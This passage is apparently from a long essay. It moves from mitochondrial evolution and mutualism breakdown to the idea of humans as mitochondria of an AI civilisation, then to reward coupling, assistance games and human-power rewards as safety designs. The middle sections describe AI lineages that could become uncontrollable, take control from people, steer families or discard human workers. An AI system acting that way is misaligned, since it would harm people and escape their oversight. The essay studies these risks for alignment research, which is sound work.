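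Total dependence does not remove the conflict between host and symbiont. If one bacterium in a host cell mutates so that it takes more of the host's food and divides twice as fast as its neighbours, its descendants take over that cell, but the cell then grows more slowly than cells without the mutation. Whether the mutation spreads overall depends on whether selection within cells is stronger than selection between them. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in the preprint *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, model this conflict for partners that cannot live apart. In their model, selection usually favours exploitation by the symbiont, especially when each host contains many symbionts or when symbionts can move between hosts. The host evolves countermeasures, and the result is often a stalemate. Lynch and colleagues add that there is little direct evidence that both partners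 in such pairs benefit.

A host can come to depend on a symbiont without benefiting from it. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, describes bacteria that take over or work their way into a basic process in the host, creating a need that did not exist before. In the same way, a village that fills in its wells after a water company arrives would go thirsty if the company left, although it has no more water than it used to. Zachar's review mentions a similar laboratory case, in which researchers infected cells with parasitic bacteria and some years later the cells could not live without them.

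One reply is that the mitochondrion's ancestor did not lose out, if success means leaving descendants. Its descendants live in nearly every complex cell on Earth, and few bacterial lineages of any age can match that.

It is less clear how much of the original bacterium has survived. Chen and colleagues could trace only about 15 per cent of the microbial contribution to the ancestral mitochondrion's proteins to Alphaproteobacteria, though gene-swapping among microbes since then may have hidden some of the bacterium's share. The rest of the proteins came from other microbes or evolved in the host's lineage. In some eukaryotes, the organelle has lost its DNA and so has no genes of its own. The mitochondrion is a mutualist in the sense that neither partner can now live without the other. No available comparison can show whether its ancestor's line would have done better outside the host.

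### The cells that lost it

By the early 2010s, biologists generally held that every eukaryote had a mitochondrion or a remnant of one. They had once thought that some living eukaryotes had never had mitochondria, because the gut parasites *Giardia* and *Entamoeba* and several other microbes from low-oxygen places seemed to have none. In 1995 Clark and Roger found that *Entamoeba* had genes for proteins found in the mitochondria of other eukaryotes. Researchers then found shrunken mitochondria in all the supposed exceptions. Some of these remnants still make ATP without oxygen, while others make none. *Giardia* has 59 mitochondrial proteins, compared with more than 1,100 in humans.

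In 2016, Karnkowska, Hampl and their colleagues reported finding no trace of a mitochondrion in *Monocercomonoides*, a swimming single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla. It makes all its ATP in the cytosol, where enzymes break down food without oxygen, and assembles its iron-sulphur clusters there too. Most eukaryotes need a mitochondrial pathway called ISC to assemble these clusters, but *Monocercomonoides* uses a different set of proteins called SUF, whose genes an ancestor acquired from bacteria.

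Microscopy had shown no mitochondrion in *Monocercomonoides*, but it had also missed the remnants of mitochondria in other species. The researchers therefore sequenced its genome and searched for the genes that even a very reduced mitochondrion would need, including those for importing proteins, moving molecules across its membranes and running the ISC pathway. They also looked for the signals that direct proteins to mitochondria. They found nothing convincing. As a check, they used similar methods to look for the proteins of the Golgi complex, which sorts and ships proteins, and found many, even though nobody had seen a recognisable Golgi in the cell.

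The first genome still had gaps, with about 1.5 per cent of its sequence unknown, so mitochondrial genes could have been missed. In *High quality genome assembly of the amitochondriate eukaryote Monocercomonoides exilis*, Treitli, Peña-Diaz and colleagues (2021) sequenced the genome again with a method that reads longer stretches of DNA. The new version had no unknown letters and was in 101 pieces instead of about 2,000, but it still contained no hallmark mitochondrial genes.

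*Monocercomonoides* belongs to the oxymonads, a group of about 140 described species that live in animal guts. In *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023) found no sign of a mitochondrion in two more oxymonads, *Blattamonas nauphoetae* and *Streblomastix strix*. The same searches recovered 10 of the 11 known import proteins in *Paratrimastix*, a free-living relative with a reduced mitochondrion, so the method can detect a remnant in a close relative. A second search, based on the well-studied mitochondria of another microbe, found 17 proteins of clear mitochondrial origin in the free-living relatives and none in the oxymonads.

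These three species probably inherited the loss from a common ancestor. If so, it happened at least 100 million years ago, because the oxymonads had already diversified by then. They have since evolved a wide range of shapes and specialised structures, so the lineage did not need mitochondria to survive and diversify.

Chen and colleagues published a separate check in October 2026. They trained a machine-learning program on mitochondrial proteins from eight well-studied species and used it to predict the mitochondrial proteins of 203 eukaryotes. *Monocercomonoides* had the fewest predicted, 23, or about 0.1 per cent of its proteins. None had a recognisable sequence directing it to the mitochondrion. The program wrongly identifies some proteins as mitochondrial, so the true number could be zero.

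The comparison cast doubt on other researchers' proposal that *Skoliomonas litria*, a more distant relative, had also lost its mitochondria. The program predicted 44 mitochondrial proteins in this species, two of them with mitochondrial targeting signals. Some of the 44 belong to families that import proteins or carry molecules across mitochondrial membranes. Chen and colleagues suspect that *S. litria* still has a very small remnant of a mitochondrion. Similar evidence had already counted against another candidate, *Iotanema spirale*, a microbe from gecko droppings. It showed no mitochondrion under the microscope, but Vargová, Hanousková and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for an Independent Hydrogenosome-to-Mitosome Transition in the CL3 Lineage of Fornicates*, found that it has genes for mitochondrial import and for ISC. The oxymonads are still the only well-supported case of complete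 loss.

The ancestors of oxymonads probably still needed their mitochondrion after SUF took over its most important job, although short accounts often say they lost it because that job was the last essential one. *Paratrimastix*, which has kept its mitochondrion, also has SUF and lacks ISC, so its common ancestor with the oxymonads must have acquired SUF while it still had a mitochondrion. In *Paratrimastix*, the organelle's only known essential task is to break down the amino acid glycine, which supplies material for a cycle that regenerates another amino acid, methionine. Oxymonads lack that cycle. Novák and colleagues suggest that moving into animal guts may have made it unnecessary, which would have left the mitochondrion with no essential task.

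So a substitute took over one job, and the cell then stopped needing the other. Even a little work can be enough to preserve the organelle. In *Entamoeba*, the remnant makes no ATP, and the cell probably assembles its iron-sulphur clusters elsewhere. The remnant apparently survives because it makes sulphur compounds that the parasite needs to form cysts.

Chloroplasts and related organelles, which descend from a different bacterium, are almost as hard to lose as mitochondria. Karnkowska and Hampl knew of only two well-documented losses. The parasite *Cryptosporidium* came to rely on its host's metabolism for what the organelle had supplied. *Haematodinium*, a parasite related to algae, already had duplicate pathways in its cytosol and kept those instead. The oxymonads lost their mitochondria by a third route, but in all three cases the cell had another way to meet its needs.

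### How often mutualisms break down

Biologists disagree about how fragile mutualisms are in general, and one loss of the mitochondrion is weak evidence on the question. In *Pathways to Mutualism Breakdown* (2006), Sachs and Simms used family trees of species to trace what happened to former mutualists. Few had become parasites, but species in many different groups had returned to living independently. Frederickson argued in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017) that biologists had exaggerated how close most mutualisms are to collapse.

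Part of the disagreement comes from grouping together different ways a mutualism can end. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) notes that mutualism can tie species to a common fate, and lists three ways it can end. One partner can start to harm the other, switch to a new partner, or give up the relationship altogether.

*Cheaters must prosper* (2015) reviewed cases in which one partner seemed to take without giving. Low-quality partners were common, but measurements of survival and reproduction gave very little evidence that any of them met the paper's definition of a cheater. A bee that visits flowers but carries little pollen may just be a poor pollinator. If it gains nothing from carrying so little, natural selection does not favour bees like it.

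Plants provide better evidence of partners leaving. In one of the oldest known mutualisms, fungi in the roots of most land plants supply nutrients from the soil in return for sugars. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identified about 25 cases in which a lineage of seed plants completely abandoned these fungi. The break was stable only when the plants had another partner in their roots or had evolved another way to get nutrients, such as trapping insects.

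That is a small number for a group with several hundred thousand species. But it may understate how often plants left, because a comparison of living species cannot count lineages that abandoned their fungi and then died out. The same bias would make having an alternative look more necessary for leaving than it is, because any plants that dropped their fungi without one are unlikely to have living descendants to study.

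Changing conditions can also break up a partnership. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes an experiment on bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids. Under stresses that threatened both partners, some survived by becoming self-sufficient. Outside the laboratory, invading ants have disrupted the partnership between African acacia trees and the native ants that live on them, according to *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, a study of legumes and their root bacteria. Bacteria that cannot make a few amino acids have far less to recover than a mitochondrion that has lost thousands of genes, so the experiment is better evidence about young partnerships than old ones.

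Frederickson's optimism is consistent with the cases in which partners have left. Mutualists seldom seem to turn on each other, and most stay together for a very long time, but some leave when they find another way to get what the partner supplied. The mitochondrion has lasted because almost no eukaryote has found another way to get everything it provides.

For people and AI, the case suggests that a bond between very different partners can last for more than a billion years but may not be permanent. The oxymonads lost the mitochondrion once they had a substitute for one of its jobs and no need for the other. Even where the bond lasted, the bacterium lost the ability to live alone and then control over its own reproduction, which should worry anyone who expects people to take the mitochondrion's place.

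## Humans as the mitochondria of an AI civilization

Several writers have compared humans in an AI civilisation to mitochondria, some as a warning and some with hope. They imagine a civilisation that AI directs and people keep running, as the nucleus directs a cell and mitochondria power it. The comparison matters for safety because almost no complex cell can leave descendants without its mitochondria, so a cell that destroyed them would end its own line. If AI could reproduce only together with people, destroying them would end its line too, so it would have a reason to keep them alive.

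### From Butler's aphid to the mitochondrion

Butler returned to machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country that destroyed its complicated machines after a civil war. The conflict began with a book arguing that machines evolve faster than any living thing and turn from servants into masters by steps too small to notice. Its author asks how many people already spend their lives tending machines, and whether man might become a parasite on them, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce.

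In *Mitochondrial Singularity*, the microbiologist and novelist Joan Slonczewski (2013) wrote, "Suppose we're becoming the mitochondria of our machines". The essay compares the genes that moved from the mitochondrion's bacterial ancestor to the cell nucleus with the abilities people have handed to machines, such as remembering telephone numbers. The comparison is loose, because a mitochondrion cannot take its genes back, while a child born today could still be taught to memorise as well as one born in 1900. Slonczewski ends with the more useful question of what people would still contribute that the machines could not do without.

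In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (*PNAS*, 2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could grow so interdependent that they become one evolutionary individual. Such an individual varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so natural selection acts on it as a unit. They imagine AI as the information centre that coordinates what people do, remember and decide, while people supply reproduction, energy and bodies.

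### What a human-AI composite would need

Life has produced new evolutionary individuals several times, and biologists classify these transitions by whether the partners were related. In a fraternal transition, relatives join, as when cells began to stay attached after dividing and became a body. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join, as when a bacterium joined a host cell and became the mitochondrion. Despite the name, the partners in an egalitarian transition may not end up sharing power, as the mitochondrion shows.

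A transition that unites relatives requires a way for them to reproduce as a group. Humans and AI would face a different problem, that of unrelated partners, who can each reproduce already but need a way to keep the pairing together from one generation to the next.

Suppose every family had an AI that advised it on health, school and money, so that the family and its AI formed a composite. Composites vary if the AIs differ in ways that affect how families live. They reproduce if the birth of a child also creates a new AI. They have heredity if the child's AI resembles the parents' AI more than the neighbours'. If those differences also affect how many children a family raises, natural selection acts on the composite. Selection on the composite stops if any of these conditions fails. For example, composites would differ only in their people if one company supplied every household with the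 same assistant, and the composite would not be passed on if children chose a new AI when they left home.

Joint reproduction could give an AI a very large stake in people, at least in the evolutionary sense that its ability to leave copies would depend on them. An AI that leaves copies only when its family has children can leave no more if the family dies out, so s is close to 1. But if nine of every ten copies come from downloads or sales to strangers, the AI's lineage would lose at most a tenth of its copies when the family dies out, and s falls to about 0.1. Giving AI a way to reproduce through people therefore does little for safety unless someone also blocks its other ways of reproducing.

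### An experiment with red and green bacteria

Any account of how groups become evolutionary individuals faces a circular problem. A group needs some way to reproduce before natural selection can act on it, but reproduction is complicated enough that one would expect it to be a product of natural selection. Rainey's solution is a scaffold, an outside condition or rule that makes two partners succeed or fail together before they have any bond of their own.

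In his example, bacteria in a pond need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. Each reed holds a separate mat of cells. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat colonise the empty reed and form a mat like their original one. The mats now vary, reproduce and resemble their parents entirely because of the reeds.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a laboratory version with two partners, carried out by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They took two strains of one bacterium, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, and put an equal mixture into 60 wells of a plastic plate. An even mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, discarded the rest, and started two new wells from each, using about 100 cells per new well. They chose wells at random in one version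 of the experiment and picked the yellowest in the other.

After 35 cycles, or ten weeks, green cells had taken over every well in the random version because they grow faster. Both colours remained where Rogers and McConnell had chosen the yellowest wells.

The cells did nothing to bring this about, since neither strain needed the other. A sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed well will often contain, by chance, as few as 40 or as many as 60 red ones, so a yellow well could easily have greenish offspring. Repeatedly choosing the yellowest wells was enough to overcome both this variation and the green strain's faster growth.

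For people, Rainey's equivalent of the plate is a law that would require everyone to have an AI device and its contents to pass to a new device for each child. He notes that parents already hand down phones along with their apps and subscriptions. He thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best, because mitochondria from two parents would be likely to conflict inside the child, and AIs might do the same.

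### Would the scaffold become unnecessary?

Rainey also expects selection to build a real bond between the partners, after which nobody will need to enforce the law. The safety value of the idea largely depends on this claim.

He starts with wells in which only one offspring in ten resembles its parent. A mutation then makes red cells in one well interact with green ones in a way that keeps the mixture even, so half of that well's offspring resemble it. Its descendants soon fill the plate. In computer models that Doulcier and colleagues published in 2020, cells evolved interactions of this kind, and offspring kept resembling their parents even after the modellers removed the scaffold.

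The bacterial experiment did not test this. Rainey presents the bond as a prediction of the models, and reports no run in which Rogers and McConnell stopped choosing yellow wells to see whether red would survive. Nothing in the reported results suggests that red would have survived, since green grew faster.

The timescale is also discouraging, since 35 cycles would take about nine or ten centuries with a human generation of 25 to 30 years. Selection in the experiment was severe, with half the wells leaving no descendants at each cycle and the other half leaving two each. A bond would take longer to evolve under any milder selection.

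Rainey himself gives a reason for doubt in discussing a different case, in which a state forces people to have children only within assigned groups and makes successful groups split in two. He thinks such groups would have a negligible chance of ever holding together without enforcement, because individuals would gain by breaking the rules. Families would face the same temptation whenever they could buy a better AI than the one they had inherited.

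Rainey argues that AI might be different because a hammer barely responds to its owner, while an AI learns from its user and reacts at once, so the two could come to depend on each other quickly. That seems right about people, but this kind of dependence comes from habit, within one lifetime, and would grow whether or not the pair ever reproduced together. It is also dependence in the wrong direction for safety. By Rainey's account, the device depends completely on its owner from the start, and selection adds the owner's dependence on the device.

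So the law would probably have to stay, and people's safety would depend on whoever enforced it. Rainey also worries about this, because a state or religious group that controlled what passed from parent to child could use the AI to steer the next generation. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, by the editors of the journal issue that included Rainey's paper, places his paper in a line of enquiry that it calls more speculative than the others.

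### Three routes to a composite

The mitochondrion's ancestor came from outside the host's lineage, but people make AI themselves. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks whether something a lineage produces can later join it as a partner, and describes three ways this might happen with AI.

In one scenario, the AI persists and improves but has no offspring. Today's large language models broadly fit this description, because companies retrain them and keep whatever worked in the previous version. Such a system could influence which people prosper and have children. At the extreme, institutions might let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI. Rainey still places this mostly outside evolution by natural selection, because the human-AI composite leaves no descendants.

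A single planet-wide system, of the kind Rainey and Hochberg described in 2025, poses a further problem because selection requires more than one candidate. Rival national systems would meet that requirement. But Rainey argued in 2023 that one society displacing another is like grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, because the winner spreads without producing offspring societies that resemble it. An AI civilisation as a whole is therefore a poor candidate for an evolutionary individual.

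In another, AI systems copy themselves with variations, form their own lineages and then team up with people. This is closest to what happened with the mitochondrion, and conflict would be likely. Rainey expects such partnerships to need policing, sanctions or the freedom to change partners. His paper also describes cancers that escaped the animal they began in and now live as parasites that pass from one animal to the next, including a tumour of dogs and another of Tasmanian devils. They show that something a lineage produces can become independent and harm it. Rainey and Hochberg similarly warn in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) that AI evolving by Darwinian rules could become impossible to predict or control.

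In the remaining possibility, from 2023, children inherit their parents' AI. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual. It would also create the strongest bond, because the number of copies of the AI would depend on the number of births. But natural selection would favour AIs that led families to have more children, regardless of how well those children lived. An AI that nudged a daughter towards early marriage and six children would leave more copies than one that helped her become an astronomer who was content without children.

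According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey aims to set out how one could recognise such a transition if it came, not to forecast one.

### Firms that copy themselves

Rainey's most practical example is about businesses rather than children. Businesses vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce, because so much of what makes a firm work is in the heads of its staff. AI could change that. Suppose a freight company in Rotterdam keeps its routines, records, training courses and decision rules in one AI system. To open in Busan, it copies the system, which then hires and trains fifty local people. The new firm resembles the old one, and if it does well, it can be copied in turn.

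Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* and concludes that such firms could set off a transition without anyone intending it. His results are preliminary and come from comparing the firms with known biological cases, so they show at most that the conditions could be met. Still, firms could reproduce this way without a new law or a wait for a generation of children. A firm might copy itself in months, and its owners would have good reason to let it.

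It would also give AI very little stake in people. The daughter firm receives a copy of the AI but no children of the workers, so it has to recruit afresh, much as the fungus in many lichens has to find a new alga each time it reproduces by spores. Such a firm needs workers but no particular ones, and in Barclay's model a replaceable partner can expect little protection. Rainey predicts that such firms would select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines. A firm that learned to manage without recruits would also be able to copy itself faster than its rivals, so the same selection that spread the composite could remove the people from it.

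Even if people remained part of an AI civilization, they might not stay in charge. In the cell, control passed to the host's nucleus. Rainey argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the partner that started the process. Control tends to pass to whichever part is best placed to manage information and reproduction, so people could be "relegated to an essential but subordinate role" even though they built the AI.

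### Where the analogy breaks down

The analogy supports the "subordinate" half of the warning better than the "essential" half. A cell cannot keep copying its nucleus without also copying its mitochondria, but anyone with suitable hardware can copy an AI system's files without a person being born. Reproduction is therefore the strangest of the contributions that Rainey and Hochberg assign to people, because AI can reproduce without it. One could reply, following Butler's clover example, that the files are useless without machines, which people are still needed to make. AI does depend on people in this way, but what it needs is their labour, which joint reproduction does nothing to secure.

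Designers can also see ahead. Bacteria could not know that losing one more gene would trap their descendants, but people who study past transitions might recognise the early stages of a new one and keep a way out. Rainey and Hochberg hope for this. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they want people to steer towards cooperation with AI while keeping human agency. Rainey is less confident that anyone would notice in time, since AI first appears as a familiar tool and may go on looking like one.

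Foresight can also shorten a partnership, because a company that wants a substitute for its workers can commission one, whereas the oxymonads' ancestor acquired its substitute through a lucky transfer of genes. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to push companies toward replacing their workers.

Speed is another difference. If developers replace their models twice a year, one human generation will see about 50 versions. A change that helped an AI spread but harmed its family would have 50 chances to take hold before the family's own success or failure affected selection once. Host cells evolved controls over bacteria that harmed them by multiplying, but human families could not evolve controls fast enough and would have to write them instead.

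Unlike mitochondria, people also have interests and can resent their position. Workers can strike, voters can change the law and parents can refuse a device. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, lists this among the usual objections to the idea that human society is turning into a higher-level individual: people are flexible, self-aware and attached to their freedom, they compete with each other, and they divide their loyalties among many groups.

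Carmel nevertheless thinks that such a transition may be under way. He measured the largest society of each period over the past 12,000 years and found that it had grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion. The number of distinct occupations rose from a handful to several thousand. Since the first cities of Mesopotamia, hardly anyone has been able to leave and survive completely independently. His evidence shows dependence and specialisation but not that societies reproduce, so it does not establish that they are evolutionary individuals. It does weaken the idea that self-awareness protects people from becoming parts of a larger individual, because people could lose the ability to live without a city while still valuing freedom.

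### Joint descent without a joint mind

The evolutionary theory does not imply that human and machine minds would blend, although talk of a merger with AI suggests it. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one, meaning a system that keeps and revises its own understanding of the world as a whole. Many biological collectives are units of selection but have no mind. Conversely, a person and an AI could become closely joined in their thinking without leaving descendants as a pair.

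Shi grades the cognitive bond in five levels:

1. A person uses AI for a task and could drop it without changing any mental habits.
2. AI organises information for the person, who still sets the goals and judges the results.
3. The two settle into lasting routines in which each one's next step depends on the other's.
4. They build up a shared record, so that what each does later depends on their history together.
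5. They jointly maintain memories of events and can revise them, use them across many kinds of thinking, and bring them to bear on the person's goals and values.

Someone who cannot find her way across town without a navigation app may still be at the second level, because needing a tool is different from thinking with it. Shi finds the second level common today, the third emerging and the fourth possible in some AI agents, but nobody has established the fifth. His proposed test for the fifth requires that a person's recollection change the AI's record, and that the AI's record change how the person later remembers and reasons. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Hochberg, 2026) likewise describes close human-AI pairs as "tightly-coupled but still distinctive agencies".

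If Shi is right, people could become parts of something that evolves as a unit and still have minds and wishes of their own. They would experience whatever the arrangement did to them, so whether it would be good for them depends on the part they would play.

### Whether the role would be good for people

According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Hochberg calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many of life's great transitions the parts lost their autonomy and more complex and stable forms still emerged. Slonczewski also accepts that machines with people inside them might build a more amazing world than people could build alone.

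A better argument for the role is that nearly everyone already lives inside institutions they did not design and could not leave, and most prefer this to living alone in a forest. Subordination also need not be miserable. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, has good reasons for handing all control to the surgeon. If the realistic alternative were a world in which AI had no use for people, an essential place in its economy would be very valuable.

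The weakness of Hochberg's argument is that the complexity and stability belong to the composite as a whole. Selection favours whatever helps the composite to spread, and the welfare of its parts matters only as far as it contributes to that. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, imagines two countries run by AI where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One is devoted to its people's pleasures. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, grows stronger, and may eventually take over the first. People who were still essential would fare better, but perhaps only well enough to stay useful.

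Even if humans became as successful in numbers as mitochondria, that would not mean they lived well. More than 20 billion chickens are alive today because they are useful to people, and few of them have enviable lives. Humans might not even be numerous, since a composite of humans and AI that needed human workers might need only a few million.

The *Scientific American* article also offers a more hopeful precedent, the survival of bacteria after animals and plants appeared. Many carried on much as before, and some found new places to live, such as animal guts. People might likewise keep a niche because they need things that machines do not, such as oxygen and food. The bacteria that carried on as before never became organelles and kept the ability to live on their own. This makes them a more attractive model for people than the mitochondrion, but the precedent does not guarantee that machines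 would leave the human niche alone.

The remaining disagreement is partly about value. Over several generations, firms or families that rewarded compliance could produce people who were content with their place. Someone who judges a life by how it feels from the inside might call that a good outcome, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves would see their contentment as a sign of how much they had lost. Rainey seems to lean towards the second view. He considers a human society organised like a beehive, with one reproductive line and everyone else serving it, and calls it "truly horrific" by the standards of people now alive.

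Both views are compatible with the idea that being essential does much more to secure survival than good treatment. How well people lived would depend on whether they could still withhold what the AI needed from them and bargain with it, which a mitochondrion cannot do.

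## Tying an AI's reward to how people fare

People would have little to bargain with if AI systems stopped needing their work. Reward coupling might still protect them, because it gives an AI more reward when people fare better.

### How large a share is enough

Suppose an agent keeps a fraction 1 − w of its own payoff and receives a fraction w of its partner's. If helping costs the agent c and gives the partner b, the agent gives up (1 − w) × c and gets back w × b. Helping therefore pays when

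w × b > (1 − w) × c, which rearranges to w > c/(b + c).

With b = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 2/12, or about 0.17. At w = 0.2 the agent gives up 1.6 and gets back 2, so it helps. At w = 0.1 it gives up 1.8 and gets back only 1, so it doesn't.

In the stake model, the same costs and benefits gave a threshold of 0.2. The coupled threshold is lower because the agent counts only part of its own payoff, so its own costs matter less to it. A share w has the same effect as a stake of w/(1 − w).

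The rule also covers harm. At w = 0.2, an AI that could gain 2 by costing people 10 would hold back, but one that could gain 6 would go ahead, and w would have to be above 0.375 to deter it. Even at w = 0.5, an AI would take from people whenever it gained more than they lost, and its own gain would stop counting only at w = 1.

A designer chooses how strongly an AI's reward depends on people's welfare (w), whereas a stake in their welfare arises from the AI's circumstances. For example, a driver who would die in the same crash as his passenger has a stake in her safety whatever his employer does. If he instead earns a bonus for each safe arrival, his reward is coupled to her safety only while someone records the arrivals correctly and keeps paying. However, a designer can use a coupled reward to tie an AI to the welfare of people it has no use for, such as the very old or the very ill.

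### Agents that share each other's hunger

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man tested coupling on simulated creatures that have to keep their energy near a safe level. Each creature earns reward by reducing its "drive", a measure of how far its energy is from that level. An earlier paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), introduced the idea's other name, "empathic coupling".

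The simplest game imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat the food or pass it to a partner that can do nothing for itself. On each turn, a well-fed agent has a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry. The game ends if either agent stays hungry for ten turns.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. The first sensed only its own energy, and the second could also see its partner's. The third could not see its partner's energy, but the researchers added half of the partner's drive, or hunger, to its own. The fourth could see its partner's energy and also had the added drive.

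Across 20 training runs of each kind, possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could see their partner was hungry. Coupled possessors kept both agents fed. In a harder game, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other, judging the partner's energy from outward signs. Pairs survived about 350 steps when the possessor only observed its partner, and about 2,100 to 2,800 when it was coupled.

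Coupling gave the possessor a motive to help its partner, but not the information to help well. Coupled possessors that could not see their partner's energy fed the partner indiscriminately, while those that could see it timed their feeding better.

The game also ended for the possessor if its partner starved, so in one sense the two already shared a fate. Uncoupled possessors still didn't learn to share, presumably because an early end didn't reduce their reward. A shared fate does not affect a trained system's behaviour unless it affects something the system acts to protect.

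In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) repeated the comparison with a simpler agent, programmed by hand so that he could inspect every step of its decisions. In a one-move game, the agent gave its food away once the weight on its partner's distress passed about 0.91. In a corridor game where energy ran down slowly, a weight of 0.25 was enough. When energy ran down faster, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue within the 18 steps available. A weight that produces help in one setting may therefore fail to do so in another.

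These experiments provide less evidence about empathy than their vocabulary suggests. As Sanyal acknowledges, his uncoupled agent could not have helped, because its partner's need could not affect its score. Yoshida and Man's agents learned their behaviour, but the uncoupled ones also had nothing to gain by sharing. Both results are predictable from the payoffs, because an agent that seeks only its own payoff won't sacrifice any of it to help a partner that can give nothing back.

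*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a related experiment that placed language models in a simulated struggle to survive. Giving the models simulated guilt and satisfaction cut unethical acts by up to 54 per cent. Cooperative acts rose by more than 1,000 per cent, but from close to zero.

### How much reward agents have to share

Yoshida and Man chose their coupling weight by hand. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculated the smallest transfer that makes cooperating more rewarding than being selfish. They studied social dilemmas, in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone would do better if all cooperated. Villagers who share a forest face one, because each gains by felling another tree, but the forest will disappear if they all keep doing so. Before playing, the players sign a contract to give each other a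 fixed share of whatever they earn.

In the two-player example, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3. For cooperating to be in each player's interest, the players have to transfer more than a quarter of their rewards to each other. The formula c/(b + c), where c is the player's loss and b is the other's gain, gives the same threshold.

Larger groups have to share more if the benefits of cooperation spread evenly. With the same costs and benefits, three players can keep at most 60 per cent of their rewards, and 101 players only about 3 per cent. But if each player's choice affects just one neighbour, everyone can still keep 75 per cent, provided each player gives the rest to the neighbour whose cooperation that player relies on.

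It matters whose welfare an AI's reward depends on, as well as how strongly. If the reward tracked average welfare in a country of 50 million people, the ruin of one village would barely change it. To deter that harm, the designers would have to tie the reward to the welfare of the people the AI's actions affect, and they would have to know in advance who those people were.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) moved from calculation to learning agents. The researchers let agents learn to be selfish, then made them share a growing portion of their reward until the group did as well as it could. Each game had five training runs. In one game, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if some are left on the tree. The agents could keep between 29 and 33 per cent of their own reward before overpicking returned. At 29 per cent, an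 agent still values its own apple two and a half times as much as any other agent's.

In another game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. The limit there was between 25 and 29 per cent. In one recorded run, an agent cleaned full time and picked no apples, but received a share of everyone else's. Sharing did not help in a third game, about mushrooms, because cooperating was already in each agent's interest.

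The method assumes that the players are rational, can make binding commitments and value a common currency equally. People and AI have no such currency, so a share of 0.17 has no definite meaning until a designer decides how many points of training reward a broken leg is worth. A voluntary contract might also fail, because a player who expects the others to cooperate anyway may see no reason to sign. An AI's designer can impose the coupling instead.

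### One payoff for both

At w = 1, the AI has no payoff of its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies this case, in which a person and a robot have the same payoff but only the person knows what it depends on. Researchers now call this setup an assistance game. The robot has to infer what the person wants from what she does, so it has reason to ask questions and accept correction. If she stops it from throwing away a chipped mug, it learns something about the payoff it is trying to raise. It would learn nothing from being stopped if it were already certain what she wanted.

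In early assistance games, the assistant had only about ten or fewer quantities to work out. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled the method up to an environment with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. But cooperation can be hard even when both players receive identical payoffs. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that, in a version where the pair interact repeatedly, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63 per cent of the best joint strategy's long-run reward, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. This is a worst-case limit, and ordinary cases may go much better.

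In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) also give the AI no payoff of its own. They reward it for human power, meaning people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, and don't ask it to work out what people want. To measure one person's power, they square the probability that she could reach each possible goal, add up the squares and take the base-2 logarithm of the total, which gives a figure in bits. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of eight goals has three bits of power. Squaring favours reliable options, so two goals she is certain to reach if she tries count for more than four that she would each reach half the time.

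The robot's reward counts a person with W bits as −2<sup>−W</sup>. Taking away someone's last real choice, which reduces her from one bit to none, lowers the total by 0.5. No gain for any one person who has at least one bit can make up for that. A further adjustment discourages the robot from reducing people's power at one time to increase it at another.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea on a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, without guessing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the reward can produce helpful behaviour, but the test involved only one person and one obstacle.

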